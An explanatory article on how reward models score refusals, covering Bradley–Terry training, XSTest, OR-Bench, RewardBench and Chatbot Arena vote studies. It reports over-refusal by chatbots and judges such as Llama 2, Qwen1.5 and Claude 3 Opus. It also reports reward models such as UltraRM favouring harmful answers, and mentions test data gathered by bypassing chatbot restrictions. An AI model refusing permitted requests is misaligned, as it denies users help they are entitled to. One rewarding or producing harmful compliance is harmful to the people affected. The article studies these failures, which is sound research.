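# Why general preference models judge refusals and harmful requests poorly

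## How a reward model scores a refusal

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a language model trained to grade answers. It takes a user's request and one possible answer and returns a single number, with a higher number meaning that people are more likely to prefer the answer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training changes the chatbot in whatever way raises its scores, so the reward model's mistakes tend to end up in the chatbot's behaviour.

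Reward models often score refusals incorrectly. Those trained mainly on comparisons of helpfulness tend to score a harmful answer above a proper refusal. Others give almost any refusal the highest score, even when the question was harmless.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a request and two answers to it, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Typically a paid labeller sees the two answers side by side and picks the better one. In many labelling interfaces, the labeller also rates how much better it is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Developers usually discard these ratings and keep only which answer won. Meta used them to train the reward model for its Llama 2 chatbot, then dropped them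 for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. An AI model can also supply the labels.

Lambert cautions that "chosen" means only that an answer beat the alternative it was shown with. If both answers to a dangerous request comply with it, one of them still goes into the data as chosen, and the reward model learns to score it above the other.

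To build the reward model, developers take a language model that already follows instructions and attach a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to the labellers' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same request. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then

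P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, a penalty that the computer averages over all pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to an answer that complies with a request and −0.8 to a refusal. The gap is 2.0, which implies a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, that a labeller prefers complying. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss on this pair is about 0.13. If the labeller prefers the refusal, the loss is about 2.13, and training corrects the gap roughly seven times as strongly. Over many similar pairs, the corrections in the two directions balance when the predicted share of labels matches the actual share, so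 the gap settles at 2.0 if 88 in 100 labels favour complying.

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 9.2 give the same 88%, and adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a request changes nothing. No particular score, including zero, therefore marks the line below which an answer is unacceptable. The formula also has no separate term for "this request should not be met". A reward model can represent that judgement only by scoring the refusal higher than every answer that complies, and it has to learn this ordering from the pairs.

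A reward model can in principle give a low score to a fluent, detailed and dangerous answer, since the request is part of its input. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a measure of whatever the labellers judged answers by, on the kinds of answers in the data. If they judged by thoroughness, the score tracks thoroughness. If no pair in the data contained a refusal, the score of a refusal is an extrapolation, probably from other answers that were short and gave the user little.

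### From scores to behaviour

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't retrain the chatbot. The chatbot writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten, and the reward model scores every complying answer above every refusal, then with 16 answers the user gets a complying one about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16), up from 10%. In the earlier example, the complying answer had an 88% preference, but best-of-N sampling would pick it over the refusal every time, even though a minority of labellers favoured the refusal.

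Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, which from here on is the trained model. It writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the trained model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the cycle starts again. Left alone, this process can push the model toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty measures the drift as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert derives what the best possible result of this compromise looks like:

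new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With scores of 1.2 and −0.8, the odds of complying rather than refusing grow by a factor of exp(2/β). If the starting model again refuses nine times in ten, and these two answers are the only possible ones, the trained model complies 45% of the time at β = 1, where the odds rise about sevenfold, and 86% of the time at β = 0.5, where they rise about 55-fold. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction is right. The size of the gap between the scores matters as well as its sign, and a weak penalty magnifies a modest mistake in the scores.

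### Refusals, needless refusals and two tests for them

A refusal is a reply that declines to give what the user asked for. The developer's written content policy sets out which requests the chatbot should answer, refuse or answer in part. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the chatbot could have answered safely. The standard example is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Lambert reproduces a reply from the early days of RLHF in which the chatbot will not help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Claude 2.1, a 2023 Anthropic model, apologised in much the same way when a user asked about Python processes on a server.

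Other requests come closer to being harmful. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from OpenAI in which the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A chatbot should answer that. If the same person asked how thieves get past security tags, the chatbot might describe the common tricks in general terms, say what staff should watch for, and leave out the instructions for removing a tag. An answer like this, which gives general information but withholds the details that could do harm, is called partial compliance.

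Research in this field often uses two collections of test prompts. One, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with a second, violent meaning, such as "kill a Python process". Others use figures of speech ("killing time" at an airport), harmless targets (weeds in a garden), safe settings such as video games, definitions, historical events, or private details of fictional characters. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing the safe questions as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without them, a chatbot that complied with everything would get a perfect result.

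Some chatbots of 2023 refused too many safe questions, while others answered too many unsafe ones. Llama 2, with the standing instructions that Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It complied fully with none of the unsafe ones. A small model from the French company Mistral fully refused under 1% of the safe questions, but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the overcautious models were reacting to single words. If "killing" appeared in safety training almost only in harmful contexts, the word alone could trigger a refusal. Meta's instructions also contributed, since removing them cut Llama 2's full refusals of safe questions to 14%. OpenAI's GPT-4 largely avoided both problems, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and 97.5% of the unsafe ones.

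XSTest consists of short English questions, each asked on its own. The XSTest paper warns that passing the test proves little, although failing it reveals a weakness. The test is also now too easy; the Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry, which covers 81 models, marks it as saturated.

OR-Bench is the larger and harder successor. Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted language model write harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that still sounded suspicious. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, which left 80,000 safe prompts. About 1,000 of these, which several leading models had wrongly refused, form a hard set. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 chatbots, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones, with a rank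 correlation of 0.89. Newer models tended to refuse fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals attached. Within single training runs, refusals of harmful prompts rose together with refusals of prompts that merely sounded harmful. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of the harmful prompts and more than 20% of the harmless ones. The researchers suggest that both kinds of prompt affect the model's weights in similar ways, so training it to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. These models were chatbots trained on example answers, whereas reward models are trained on pairs of answers. Still, developers build reward models from the same kind of language model, so the same confusion could easily arise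 in them.

### Two errors behind one accuracy figure

A reward model can misjudge refusals in two ways. It can score a harmful answer above a warranted refusal, or a needless refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless request. Should-refuse accuracy is the share of harmful requests for which the model scores the refusal higher, and should-respond accuracy is the share of harmless requests for which it scores the helpful answer higher. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) found public reward models with each of these faults.

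Developers often report a single accuracy instead, the percentage of all test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. This is a weighted average of the accuracy on harmful requests and the accuracy on harmless ones, and the weights depend on how many of each the test contains. A test might have 1,000 pairs, each with one refusal and one complying answer, where only 50 of the requests are harmful. A reward model that always scores the complying answer higher gets all 950 harmless pairs right and all 50 harmful ones wrong, for an accuracy of 95%. A model that gets 94% of each kind right has an accuracy of only 94%. A developer who chose between them by overall accuracy would train a chatbot with the reward model that never favours a refusal.

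Two reward models with opposite faults can get the same accuracy, even on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. One might get every harmless pair right and half of the harmful ones, while the other does the reverse. Both score 75%, but the first would push a chatbot toward complying with harmful requests and the second toward refusing harmless ones. Accuracy also ignores the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair. A refusal that wins by 0.1 counts the same as one that wins by 5, yet in reinforcement learning the first barely changes the chatbot's behavior and the second changes it a great deal.

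### Three suspected causes

The first possible cause is the composition of the training data. A reward model trained on few pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful answer is unlikely to score refusals highly. If refusals won nearly every time they appeared, the model may give a high score to anything worded as an apology, whatever the request was.

Another problem is that developers want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims conflict when a request is dangerous. When a single score combines them, enough helpfulness can outweigh the harm, or the reverse, and their relative weights are whatever the mix of training pairs happened to produce.

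A preference label records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. The training data therefore doesn't distinguish a refusal that lost because the labeller thought the request was fine from one that lost because it was curt or preachy. Two labellers may also disagree about whether a request was dangerous, and their labels don't show that either.

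## What RewardBench found about reward models and refusals

In 2024 Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. It holds nearly 3,000 prompts on ordinary chat, trick instructions, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with one good answer and one bad one, so random guessing scores 50%. A bad answer might contain a bug, a factual error or harmful content. The researchers tested more than 80 models on it, and the safety results varied more than almost anything else they measured.

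### The 740 safety pairs

The reward model should prefer the safe reply in the 490 safety pairs where the request is harmful, and the helpful answer in the other 250, where the request is harmless.

RewardBench takes its harmful requests from three sources. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 200 of them from human examples, half asking for dangerous information and half for offensive text. GPT-3.5 also wrote the refusals, because GPT-4's were less varied and less detailed. The harmful answers came from Dolphin, an uncensored version of the small Mistral 7B model, and people checked that each one was harmful. Another 154 pairs use unsafe questions from XSTest. RewardBench leaves out the other 46 unsafe XSTest questions because no available model would comply with them and the researchers didn't think it feasible to have people write the toxic answers. The last 136 requests come from Do Not Answer, a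 collection of questions that a responsible chatbot should decline. The good answer in those pairs is a harmless reply, which needn't be a flat refusal.

RewardBench uses all 250 safe questions from XSTest as its harmless prompts. Each is paired with a good answer that complies and a bad one that refuses, at least in part. If none of the researchers' models had refused a question, they used a stock apology as the bad answer. Refusals tend to be shorter than compliant answers, so a reward model that simply scored longer answers higher would probably do well on these 250 pairs and badly on the other 490, where refusing is the good answer.

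A reward model that always preferred the refusal would get about 66% of the 740 pairs right, and one that never did would get about 34%. The paper also prints a single safety score for each model, but those scores are hard to use. Lambert and colleagues describe them as averages weighted by the number of prompts, but weighting Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's subset scores that way gives 71%, not the 76.3% in the paper. The table below therefore uses the subset scores. Its middle column combines the scores for the four sets of harmful requests, weighted by size.

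| Model | Dangerous requests only | All harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 93.0% | 92% | 87.2% |
| RLHFlow pair-preference model (8B) | 93.0% | 86% | 96.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, as a judge | 95.5% | 91% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 81.0% | 82% | 95.2% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 93.0% | 89% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 86% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 39% | 94.8% |
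| PairRM | 9.0% | 23% | 95.2% |

### Three ways of scoring refusals

UltraRM-13B, an open reward model from 2023, tends to prefer compliance. It scored the refusal higher for only 18 of the 100 dangerous requests and 21 of the 100 offensive ones. A fuller table in the same paper gives 30 and 28 instead, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but both sets of figures are well below the 50 expected by chance. UltraRM correctly preferred compliance on 94.8% of the harmless questions, and it preferred the refusal on 66.2% of XSTest's unsafe questions. The harmful answers to those unsafe questions came from a mix of chatbots and from the researchers themselves, so the answers may have been less thorough than Dolphin's and easier for a refusal to beat.

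A low should-refuse score isn't always a defect, because some developers put a separate safety filter around their chatbot and want the reward model to judge only helpfulness. Lambert and colleagues concede that their benchmark may be unfair to such systems. The score matters when a developer relies on such a reward model to judge safety as well as helpfulness.

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat has the opposite fault. It preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests, but it also preferred the refusal for 58% of the harmless ones. It isn't a reward model in the usual sense. It is a chatbot that Alibaba trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a chatbot on preference pairs without first building a reward model. Researchers can still read scores off such a chatbot. The method comes from rearranging the previous section's formula for the ideal result of reinforcement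 learning:

score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the request

The constant cancels out when comparing two answers to the same request, so the answer with the higher score is the one whose probability rose by the larger factor during training. Qwen's 41.6% means that training usually raised the probability of the needless refusal by a larger factor than that of the helpful answer. The chatbot itself wouldn't necessarily refuse 58% of the questions, since the refusals may have started out very unlikely.

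All seven Qwen1.5 chatbots in the benchmark show the same pattern, with should-respond accuracies between 16.8% and 42.0%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on UltraRM, because the calculation requires probabilities from the exact model that training started from, and Alibaba didn't document which model that was. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used the wrong starting model for other chatbots, the results fell to roughly chance. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat also scored only 57.3% on the ordinary chat pairs, where most good reward models exceed 90%, although it did well on code and mathematics.

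A reward model with eight billion parameters can evidently learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. ArmoRM, built on Meta's Llama 3 8B, preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests and all of XSTest's unsafe ones, and the helpful answer for 87.2% of the harmless ones. Another model of the same size from RLHFlow, the group behind ArmoRM, preferred the helpful answer for 96.4% of the harmless requests but did worse than ArmoRM on Do Not Answer (62.5% against 79.4%). In OR-Bench, chatbots that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. These two reward models show a slight trade-off of the same kind, but both are far better than UltraRM on one kind of request and Qwen on the other.

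RewardBench also tested judge models, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare answers. They differed in the same way as the reward models. Claude 3 Opus leaned toward refusals and preferred a needless refusal for 22% of the harmless questions. GPT-4o did so for only about 5%, but it failed to prefer the refusal for more of the harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct chose the helpful answer for 97.2% of the harmless questions, but the safe reply for only about 61% of the harmful ones. A developer who uses one of these models to label preference pairs is likely to get a reward model with a similar leaning.

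### What UltraRM learned from

UltraRM's training data largely explains its scores. Much of it comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a data set built to give open-source developers a cheap substitute for human comparisons. The researchers collected 63,967 instructions from six public data sets and had four chatbots, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. None of the ratings covered harm, and the researchers had also chosen the instructions to test those same four abilities.

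Cui and colleagues averaged the ratings to turn them into preferences. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one chatbot gives accurate, complete instructions that earn a 5 on every scale. Another chatbot refuses. Its refusal is honest and contains nothing false, so it might get 5 for truthfulness and 5 for honesty, but only 1 for following the instruction and 1 for helpfulness. The averages are 5 and 3, so the dangerous answer is marked as chosen. GPT-4 could have given the dangerous answer lower ratings anyway, but none of the categories was an obvious place to do so.

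UltraRM's training data also included three older collections of human preferences: votes on answers in online discussions, comparisons of summaries, and the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data, without the harmlessness half. UltraRM therefore had many examples of one answer being more useful than another, but no collection in which people had compared answers for safety.

GPT-4 could probably have distinguished harmful answers from safe ones. In RewardBench, a January 2024 version of GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the safe reply for 83% of the harmful requests and the helpful answer for 96.4% of the harmless ones. The comparison is loose because UltraFeedback used an earlier version with different instructions. Still, the result makes it more likely that the problem was what Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate, rather than its ability to recognise harm.

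UltraRM's original evaluation couldn't have revealed the problem, because Cui and colleagues measured its agreement with human choices on four data sets that covered only helpful dialogue, answers to factual questions, summaries and online discussions. UltraRM averaged 71.0%, compared with 60.1% for the best comparable open model. RewardBench later included Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, on which UltraRM agreed with the human labels only 44.2% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even ArmoRM reached just 58.8% on the same comparisons, which suggests that many of the labels are noisy or depend on something other than whether an answer refuses.

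### Two versions of Zephyr

UltraRM and ArmoRM differ in starting model, size, training method and data. Two versions of the Zephyr chatbot allow a closer comparison. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a small model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. According to Lambert and colleagues, the alpha and beta versions differ only in how the UltraFeedback pairs were filtered. When used as reward models, alpha scored 74.3 on safety and beta scored 61.0.

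| Type of request | Zephyr alpha | Zephyr beta |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Offensive | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe | 79.2% | 61.7% |
| Do Not Answer | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| XSTest, safe | 96.8% | 97.6% |

The whole difference comes from the harmful requests. Alpha preferred the safe reply in about 66% of those pairs and beta in about 49%, weighted by size. The two scored nearly the same on the harmless questions.

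Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the data, but their sentence is ambiguous about which version had them removed. The result doesn't settle it either. If refusals mostly won their comparisons in UltraFeedback, removing them would have taken away the pairs that taught the model to refuse, so beta would be the filtered version. If refusals mostly lost, as one would expect when responses are rated for helpfulness, those pairs taught the model not to refuse. Removing them would have made the model safer, so alpha would be the filtered version.

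The comparison still suggests that data composition matters, because changing only the filtering moved should-refuse accuracy by about 17 points. It also casts doubt on simple rules such as "include more refusals." Training on pairs in which the rejected answer is a refusal of a harmful request makes a reward model worse at judging such requests, and a data set rated for helpfulness may contain many of these pairs.

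### A harder test with one side missing

By 2025 the strongest reward models were hard to tell apart on RewardBench, and developers had been tuning their models with the benchmark in mind. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor. Most of its prompts are questions from real users that no earlier test had included. In most of its sections, a reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

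The safety part has 450 requests, adapted from CoCoNot, a data set about when chatbots shouldn't comply. Each comes with one reply that properly declines and three that comply. For some kinds of request, the grading rules allow the declining reply to comply in part. GPT-4o checked the answers against those rules, and the researchers verified half of the data by hand. They dropped several categories that developers disagree about, including questions about subjective matters and requests that treat the chatbot as a person.

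On the second RewardBench, the 20 models with the best overall results scored between 86.0% and 96.9% on safety, although none scored above 56% on following precise instructions. To get a safety item right, a reward model must score the refusal above all three other answers. If those comparisons were independent, 90% on this test would correspond to about 96.5% on single pairs. They surely aren't independent, but the calculation gives an idea of how much harder this format is. ArmoRM got about 92% of the harmful pairs right in the first RewardBench and scored 82.2% on safety in the second.

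The complying answers may have made the task easier. Most recent chatbots properly declined the requests, so Malik and colleagues had to collect complying answers from weaker or less restricted models, or use prompts that bypassed a chatbot's restrictions. Some of those answers were probably clumsier than the refusals as well as more harmful, so a reward model could have rejected them for their poor quality rather than their harmfulness.

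The larger problem is that all 450 requests call for a full or partial refusal, although Malik and colleagues describe the safety part as a test of whether reward models can correctly comply or refuse. A scorer that always ranked refusals first would get a perfect score. The second benchmark would not detect Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's preference for needless refusals, which the 250 harmless pairs in the first benchmark exposed. The scores of around 90% show that leading reward models have largely stopped favoring harmful answers as UltraRM did, but not whether some of them now favor needless refusals.

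### The same starting model with different data

Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the data and the training settings. These models allow cleaner comparisons between data sets than reward models from different groups do.

The training data came from two collections of preference pairs. The larger, from the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 project, has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The smaller, from the Chinese developer Skywork AI, has about 80,000. The reward models were built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chatbot trained only on example answers. The best one trained on the Tulu data scored 81.1% on safety. The Skywork data gave 88.0% with fewer than a third as many pairs, and both together gave 89.8%.

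| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.3% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4% | 83.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% |

Training on the Skywork data gave scores 5 to 9 points higher than training on the Tulu data, whatever the starting point. Combining the two datasets improved the safety score only for Tulu 3 8B SFT. For the other four, the combination scored 2 to 4 points lower on safety than the Skywork data alone, even though it raised the average over all skills. Malik and colleagues reported the best of several training runs, chosen by overall performance, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the advantage of the Skywork data is too consistent to be explained by variation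 between runs.

Of the 81,973 pairs in the mix described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), 6,709, or about 8%, are safety pairs from WildGuardMix, a data set with labels for whether each request is harmful and whether each answer refuses or complies. The researchers turned these labels into preferences by a fixed rule. If the request was harmful (their example is a request for bomb-making instructions), they marked a refusal as chosen and a complying answer as rejected. If it was harmless (their example is a request for a cake recipe), they did the reverse.

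This construction avoids the difficulty with UltraFeedback because the label depends on the request, so a refusal can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another. To fit such pairs, a reward model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones rather than reward apologetic wording in general. When Malik and colleagues added some 270,000 Tulu pairs, WildGuardMix's share of the data dropped from about 8% to about 2%, which may be why the safety scores usually fell.

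But most of the mix is unrelated to safety. About 59,500 pairs come from Magpie, a collection of synthetic conversations, and half of those are about mathematics. The safety pairs are the most likely reason the Skywork mix does better for this purpose, but Malik and colleagues did not train a reward model on the mix without them, so their comparison shows only that one whole collection is better than another.

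Liu and colleagues observed something that complicates that explanation. Before choosing the safety pairs, they trained an early reward model on the rest of their data and ran it on WildGuardMix. It already preferred the right answer for most of the straightforward requests, so they discarded those and concentrated on adversarial ones, whose wording disguises what the user wants. The early model had therefore learned to handle most straightforward harmful requests without any pairs collected for safety.

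The model could have learned to judge refusals in two ways. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores refusals well, labelled the Magpie pairs, so some of its judgement may have passed into the new model even through data on other subjects. The starting model also matters, though starting from a chatbot can help or hurt. Reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on both collections scored 82.7% on safety when they started from the raw Llama 3.1 8B and 89.6% when they started from Meta's chatbot version, which had already learned to refuse. With Qwen 2.5, starting from the raw model gave a higher score (83.1%) than starting from the chatbot (79.8%). UltraRM started from the older Llama 2 13B, so its data may not be the only reason it did so badly.

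Model size seems to matter less. On the combined data, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.4% on safety, slightly below the 8B version.

The Skywork advantage might also come partly from similarities between the training data and the tests. Three of the eight language models that wrote the answers in WildGuardMix were versions of Dolphin. An older version of Dolphin wrote the harmful answers to RewardBench's dangerous and offensive requests and was in the pool of models that supplied answers for RewardBench 2. A reward model trained on the Skywork pairs may have learned to penalize Dolphin's style as well as harmful content. Neither group of researchers checked for this. A test with harmful answers from unrelated models could show whether it happened.

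### From benchmark scores to chatbots

Skywork has since built a much larger dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, and eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks its developers used, and they also report leading results on safety. Their 1.7B model beat the best earlier 70B model on average. A public reward model that failed to recognize harmful requests, as UltraRM did, would now be well behind the best available.

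Developers want an accurate reward model because they use it to train a chatbot, but there is little evidence on how its accuracy affects that chatbot. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same chatbot. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its picks. But they measured quality only on mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, following instructions and general chat, and did not test whether the chosen answers refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

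A further experiment used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with reinforcement learning. Once a reward model scored about 50% on the benchmark overall, a higher score made little difference to the chatbot's average on nine tasks. A mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot mattered much more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family, and also when it was trained only on the Skywork data while the chatbot was trained on prompts from the Tulu collection. So the Skywork data, which gave the best safety scores for four of the five starting models, was a poor choice on its own for this chatbot's reward model.

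## What Chatbot Arena votes teach a reward model

Much of UltraRM's training data came from GPT-4's ratings, none of which covered harm. Votes by ordinary users can produce the same fault. The best-known votes come from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. A visitor to the website types any request, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site ranks chatbots by these votes and has published large batches of them, which developers use as preference pairs.

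The person who writes a request on Chatbot Arena also votes on the answers, so someone who asks for something dangerous has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal. Paid labellers often have instructions for judging answers to harmful requests, but Arena visitors have no content policy to apply.

### How refusals fare in the vote

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examines 49,938 Arena votes, each comparing two answers to a single request. Pasch sorted 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model that sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. Ethical refusals cite harm, law or propriety, while technical refusals cite a limitation, such as having no access to live data. In answers with a disclaimer, the chatbot mentions a concern or limitation but still attempts the task.

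| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters dislike all refusals, but they dislike ethical refusals most. They are much more tolerant of answers that raise an ethical concern and then help. Some of these answers comply only partly, and some comply fully with a warning.

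Voters were probably right to reject many of the refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence and illegal activity, flagged the request in only 796 of the 2,655 ethical refusals. The other 70% included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and votes against refusing those are useful training data.

Even when the tool did flag the request, refusals won only 11% of votes and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged requests. Developers usually discard ties before training, which leaves refusals winning about one in five of the remaining votes on flagged requests and one in nine on unflagged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that matched these proportions would penalize refusals less on flagged requests but still score them about 1.4 below the competing response, compared with 2.1 below on unflagged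 requests.

Refusals did relatively well on requests flagged for illegal activity, winning 15% and losing 34%, but won only 5% on requests flagged for violence. The moderation tool is an imperfect guide to which refusals were right, since it can miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones.

Longer ethical refusals won more often, with a win rate 9 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation in length. Those that stayed closer to the subject of the request also did slightly better. Some voters were presumably rejecting a curt stock apology rather than the decision to refuse.

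### Finding out what the votes reward

Pasch decided in advance to look for refusals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the important differences between answers without a preset list of what to look for. The paper applies it to Arena and six other data sets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

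The method has three steps. First, a language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. The autoencoder has 32 features and uses about four for each pair of answers. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

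To name each feature, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is especially strong, and GPT-5 describes how the answers differ, for example "refuses user's request". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgements correlate with the feature's actual values. On Arena, 22 features passed this test.

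The last step relates each feature to the votes through a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote. Including length matters because voters often favour longer answers and refusals tend to be short. Movva and colleagues then convert β into the change in an answer's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than the other answer, rather than less.

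Movva and colleagues found that refusing had the largest effect on Arena, lowering the win rate by 31 points. If the order of the two answers makes no difference, the refusing answer wins about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%. Pasch found a much larger penalty, probably because the two studies measured different things. Movva and colleagues' feature was active in 16% of pairs, although only 8.8% contained an explicit refusal, so it must also pick up milder reluctance.

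A related feature, avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay, lowered the win rate by 14 points. The effect was the same when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so Arena voters seem to like some of this content itself, as well as disliking refusals. But another feature, which GPT-5 described as producing explicit content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only about one point. The short descriptions evidently leave out some of the differences between features.

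The features capture most of what a reward model can learn from Arena. Movva and colleagues measured predictions by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features scored 0.700, and a reward model trained on the same votes scored 0.716. The features correlate with the votes, but the researchers say they can't be sure that the features cause them. This hardly matters for a reward model, because training favors any pattern that predicts the labels.

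The autoencoder takes only the answers as input. Adding the request didn't consistently improve the predictions, but without it the refusal feature can mix warranted refusals with needless ones. Movva and colleagues checked the pairs where the feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and that the winning answer often supplied the unsafe content.

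### The same behaviour in other data sets

Other groups of labellers judged similar behaviour very differently. The table gives the feature most relevant to refusals for each of five data sets. Some features describe refusing and others describe complying, so a minus sign doesn't always mean the labellers disliked refusals.

| Data set | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
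| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 points | 23% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 points | 15% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points | 27% |

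Anthropic's labellers, who compared answers for harmlessness in part of the data, tended to reject compliance with violent or illegal requests. The labellers for PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set built for safety research, did too. The Anthropic figure is less informative than the others because the features explain that data set poorly. They achieve only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% on Arena.

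In PRISM, people discussed values and contested subjects such as abortion with 21 chatbots. They disliked refusals and wanted substantive answers, but they also gave lower ratings to answers that stated a definite opinion. These ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge refusals of dangerous requests.

The Tulu result may help explain why reward models trained on Tulu pairs did worse on safety than those trained on Skywork pairs. If the Tulu labels favour answers that break content guidelines, training on them may have made the models worse on safety, and Skywork's safety pairs may account for the rest of the gap.

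A data set can also lack information about refusals. In Community Alignment, a single chatbot wrote four answers to each request, following instructions to make them reflect different values. The answers differ in what they recommend, and none of the features Movva and colleagues found in the data concerns refusing. More votes on those answers wouldn't help, since voters can express a preference about refusals only when one answer refuses and another doesn't.

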